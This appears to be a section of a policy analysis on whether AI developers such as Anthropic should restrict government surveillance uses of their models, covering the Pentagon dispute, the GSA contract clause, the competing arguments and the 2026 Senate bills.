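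### Procurement rules beyond the Pentagon

Hegseth's January order applies only to the Defense Department. President Trump's June memorandum on AI extended a similar principle to national security agencies in general.

The most direct proposal for civilian agencies came from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing agreements for use across the government. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for AI contracts that would let agencies use a model for any lawful government purpose and stop the model from refusing work because of its developer's discretionary policies. It is unclear whether the GSA has adopted the clause.

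Rules for civilian agencies could affect domestic surveillance more than the Pentagon's do, because civilian agencies hold the records in case 3 and already screen public posts like those in case 4. Under the GSA's draft, Anthropic's ban on using Claude to suggest whom to investigate would not apply where the law allows that use. A developer that wanted to keep such a ban would have to stop selling through those agreements.

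## Whether companies should set this limit

Officials who want "any lawful use" contracts object to private limits on principle as well as in practice. They think a company should not decide what the government may do, even if the company's rule is a good one. Some supporters of Anthropic's bans agree.

### The argument against private limits

In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) agrees with Anthropic on surveillance and calls the Pentagon's supply-chain designation an abuse of power. But he objects to private firms dictating how public institutions may use a critical technology, which he calls "reverse regulation".

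He starts from the principle that the people and their elected representatives should decide how far state power extends. Few would dispute that, but a contract restriction may not decide how far state power extends. When a developer refuses, the government keeps all its legal powers and loses only one supplier's help. The refusal limits the state only if no other supplier is an adequate substitute. His objection is therefore strongest where a private ban would be most effective.

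Gantt also argues that a company's leaders are unaccountable because nobody elected them, their views may not match the public's, and they answer to shareholders. He wrote in June, after Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, and he expected its legal duties to investors to count against keeping a costly ban. That seems overstated, because American law gives directors wide discretion and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The company's view on surveillance may also be popular. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* cites the advocacy group's own poll, which found "overwhelming concerns" among voters about government surveillance with AI. But another company's ban might not be popular.

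A developer can also change its terms quietly. Gantt's example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when its models are too dangerous to release. Anthropic weakened the policy, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said "unilateral commitments" made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". A developer would need the government's consent to change a signed contract, but an agency would hardly object to looser terms, and the people the ban protects would have no say.

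Finally, Gantt fears that private bans reduce the pressure for legislation. He argues that if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, nobody would have protested or held a hearing, and voters would have learned less about what the administration wanted. He contrasts this with the 1970s, when a Senate inquiry exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and Congress responded by passing FISA.

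The events of 2026 partly support him. Anthropic's ban applied to the Pentagon for about two years without attracting much attention, and senators introduced bills on military AI surveillance only after the company and the Pentagon fell out. But Congress also failed to restrict data purchases in 2024, before anyone was arguing about AI contracts, so it evidently has other reasons for not acting. Public exposure doesn't always lead to stricter law. Gantt mentions that Congress amended FISA in 2008 after revelations about the NSA, but those amendments created Section 702.

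### A stronger version of the government's case

Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations exaggerates the effect of two bans. A better argument against company limits concerns a programme that public institutions have examined closely, such as Section 702. Congress has repeatedly debated it, judges review its rules, and auditors check its use. A developer that barred its model from handling Section 702 data would be substituting its own judgment for theirs, without having seen the classified evidence of what the programme achieves. Companies with very different values would have the same freedom. One might forbid agencies from using its model to enforce environmental law, and another might rule out tax investigations of the wealthy.

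This argument is much weaker for purchased location data. Congress has never specifically approved warrantless purchases of Americans' movements, and the executive branch has not published its legal reasoning. Voters also can't easily hold officials accountable for rules they don't know about. Strover (2026), in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 72% of American adults said they had little or no understanding of the laws protecting their data privacy. Strover argues for stronger democratic control over both companies and the state, and wants neither to have the final say.

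### The argument for private limits

Wittes argues that a company may choose what uses it sells its product for, and that a government that dislikes the terms can buy a different product. Gantt accepts that Anthropic has this legal right. There is also a moral argument, since no one is obliged to do work just because it is lawful. Employees make this choice too. According to Strover, OpenAI's lead robotics researcher resigned over the company's Pentagon contract.

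Supporters also point out that the law has not kept up with AI. Senator Slotkin told defence officials at a hearing that there was "really no law" on their use of AI and blamed Congress, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. This gap in the law is a good reason for a developer to set a temporary limit, but a weaker one once Congress has considered the question.

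A refusal can also make abuse harder and bring it to public attention. Gizmodo's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Mass Surveillance Amid Pentagon's Fight With Anthropic* reports that Senator Wyden called Anthropic's restrictions the "bare minimum" and promised legislation. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill in June, and Coons's office, in *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), linked it to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist companies that insisted on safeguards. So a private ban can encourage legislation if it causes a public fight, even if Gantt is right that a quiet ban delays it.

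### What earlier technology companies did

Other companies stood between agencies and the information they wanted long before AI developers faced this question. Rozenshtein (2018) calls firms such as Apple, Google and Facebook, whose cooperation the government needs, "surveillance intermediaries." According to *Developments in the Law* (2018), they can decide "just how easy or difficult" it will be for police to get people's information.

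According to Rozenshtein, technology companies resist government surveillance by insisting on formal legal process, challenging demands in court, designing products that are harder to search, and campaigning for changes in the law. In 2016 Apple fought a court order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The government dropped the case after an outside party got into the phone. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's programmes, eight large technology companies published an open letter calling for reform. *The Internet Giants Oppose Surveillance—but Only When the Government Does it*, published in The Nation, objected that surveillance infrastructure would survive in the private sector whatever happened to the NSA.

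Companies have a harder time resisting demands that are secret. Reason noted that the FISA Court rejected none of the 1,856 surveillance requests it received in 2012, though the government withdrew one. Companies could not tell their users about the orders they received. Outsiders also know little about how companies handle ordinary legal demands, so for *Internet Technology Companies as Evidence Intermediaries*, Fang (2024) interviewed law enforcement agents and the companies' legal staff.

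*Surveillance Intermediaries* argues that whether such resistance is good for democracy depends on its form. Companies strengthen public control over surveillance when they mobilise opinion or make agencies answer to courts and Congress, but weaken it when they redesign their products so that the government can't use its lawful powers.

An AI developer that supplies analysis is in a different position from a company that holds data:

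- **The role of judges.** A phone company can insist on a warrant, which brings a judge into the decision. An agency that already has the data needs no court order to analyse it, so a developer's refusal brings in nobody else.
- **The freedom to refuse.** A phone company must eventually obey a valid order. A developer can normally decline a sale for any reason, although Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove that choice.
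- **The customer.** Apple's customers include the people whose phones the FBI wants to search, so it has a commercial reason to protect them. A developer's customer may be the agency doing the searching.
- **The alternatives.** Often only one company holds a suspect's records, but several can supply a model to read them.

A developer is therefore less likely than a phone company to frustrate a lawful investigation, but its refusal also protects people less. Anthropic's public stand against the Pentagon resembles the campaigning that Rozenshtein thinks helps democracy. A model that refuses requests is closer to the redesigned products that concern him, at least when Congress has authorised the surveillance.

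### Two hard examples

Suppose that after a terrorist attack, Congress votes by a large majority to let the Defense Department analyse the travel records of everyone who flew in the previous month. The law requires court supervision and independent audits, and it expires after a year. Most voters support it, but the department can't use one developer's model for the analysis because that developer bans mass surveillance.

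The developer can't argue that Congress has neglected the issue. Like other suppliers, it can still decline to take part, but it should do so openly and early enough for the department to find a replacement. In 2026, Amodei offered to help with such a transition. If no other model were good enough, the refusal would amount to a veto over an elected legislature, and Congress would have a much stronger case for compelling the company to help.

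Less dramatic conflicts may be more common. Wittes mentions a dataset showing where Americans live in an area the military is considering bombing. A carelessly worded ban on analysing data about Americans could prevent planners from using a model to avoid killing those Americans.

Suppose another developer has a well-known ban on mass surveillance but drops it from one agency's contract to beat a competitor, and neither the developer nor the agency announces the change. Gantt warns about this situation. The published ban would do harm by reassuring people who might otherwise have pressed Congress for a law.

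Defenders of private limits could reply that public rules can disappear just as fast. President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's safeguards on AI in national security with only a signature. But he published the memorandum, so critics could respond. A developer could reduce this difference by publishing every exception to its surveillance rules, or at least the number of exceptions if the contracts are classified. The example is a good reason not to rely on private bans, but a weak reason to prohibit them, because without the developer's ban the agency would have had no such limit in the first place.

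### What the companies want from Congress

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want legislation. Nazzaro reports in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* that Amodei told CBS News it is "Congress's job" to deal with AI's effect on domestic surveillance, and that in the long run Congress should catch up with the technology. That suggests he sees Anthropic's ban as a stopgap. OpenAI endorsed legislation on domestic surveillance in July.

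Gantt also quotes Anthropic's call in June for a transparent and fair "statutory process." But the company was objecting to the government forcing it to disable its newest models. The quotation shows that Anthropic wants clear legal limits on how the government can treat AI companies, which is a separate issue from limits on how agencies can use AI.

### The 2026 bills

Several proposals would restrict the Defense Department's use of AI to watch people in the United States:

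| Proposal | Surveillance it would restrict | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113) | Monitoring or profiling people without an individual legal basis | Sent to committee in March |
| Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656) | Identifying, tracking, scoring or keeping files on US persons | Sent to committee in June |
| Coons and Reed's Responsible AI in Defense Act (S. 4707) | Mass surveillance of people inside the country | Sent to committee in June, largely copied into the Senate defence bill |
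| Senate defence bill (S. 4784) | Unspecified "prohibited uses" in the committee's summary | Approved by committee in June |

Slotkin's Senate bill is the shortest. It would prohibit the department from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis", wherever the data came from. That would forbid case 2, because the agency has no individual reason to examine each person whose phone was at the protest. It would also protect foreign students. A second sentence forbids using AI "solely" to monitor activities protected by the First Amendment, which repeats the weakness of earlier rules. The bill creates no penalty for unlawful surveillance, and its only reporting requirement concerns waivers for weapons.

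Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, is far more detailed. It covers querying and analysis as well as collection, and lists forbidden purposes such as matching a person's identity across datasets, mapping associations and compiling watchlists. It makes exceptions for cybersecurity, specific threats to the military, and people who have consented. But the main ban protects only US persons who are in the country, so it would not cover foreign students. A separate provision on public and purchased data applies only if the department's "primary purpose" is to circumvent legal protections, which would be difficult to prove.

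The bill also requires senior approval, logging and notice to Congress for high-risk uses, including domestic analysis of individuals. A critic quoted in the University of Georgia's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of* complained that an under secretary such as Emil Michael could approve these uses. That worry is fair for lethal targeting, but the bill does not let an under secretary waive its surveillance ban.

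The *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Senator Chris Coons's office describes the Coons-Reed bill as prohibiting military AI for "mass surveillance of persons inside the United States". BillTrack50 (2026) indicates that one of the bill's limits depends on whether the department has a warrant. Unless the law defines "mass surveillance" clearly, the department could again argue that the term excludes purchased data.

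Accounts differ on how much of Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposal survives in the Senate defence bill. Her office lists her act among the provisions that the Senate Armed Services Committee included (*Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee*, 2026). But Liang found that the text largely follows Coons and Reed and is less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival proposals (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The committee's summary does not spell out the prohibited uses. The two accounts could both be true if the committee adopted Slotkin's subjects but not her wording.

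The House version is weaker. Liang reports that its committee draft required the Pentagon to update its own policy on military AI and left it more discretion. The full House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to POGO (2026). The Senate failed to bring its version to the floor, so negotiators may have to work from the Senate committee's text. Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the two versions on 15 October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

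The Pentagon says it already complies with the limits Slotkin wants, according to Newswav. If so, a statute would require little change at the Pentagon. A statute would also help developers, because a contract for all lawful uses would exclude whatever Congress had prohibited, and no company would have to negotiate the ban or risk punishment for insisting on it.

These bills would not restrict the FBI, immigration agencies or tax authorities, so they would do little about cases 3 and 4 unless the military was involved. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that Senator Adam Schiff was drafting limits on both weapons and domestic surveillance, but the title of the bill he introduced in June, U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), mentions only weapons. Another of his bills, summarised in *S-4402-119*, would require the executive branch to report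 how it uses AI to access raw FISA data. This would help Congress learn whether anything like case 5 happens, but would not prohibit it.

A group of state attorneys general wants Congress to go further and cover federal agencies generally. *Attorney General Bonta Calls on Congress to Stop Government Mass Surveillance* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, describes their request that Congress require warrants for access to Americans' digital data. They also want agencies to delete unlawfully collected information, along with AI models related to it.
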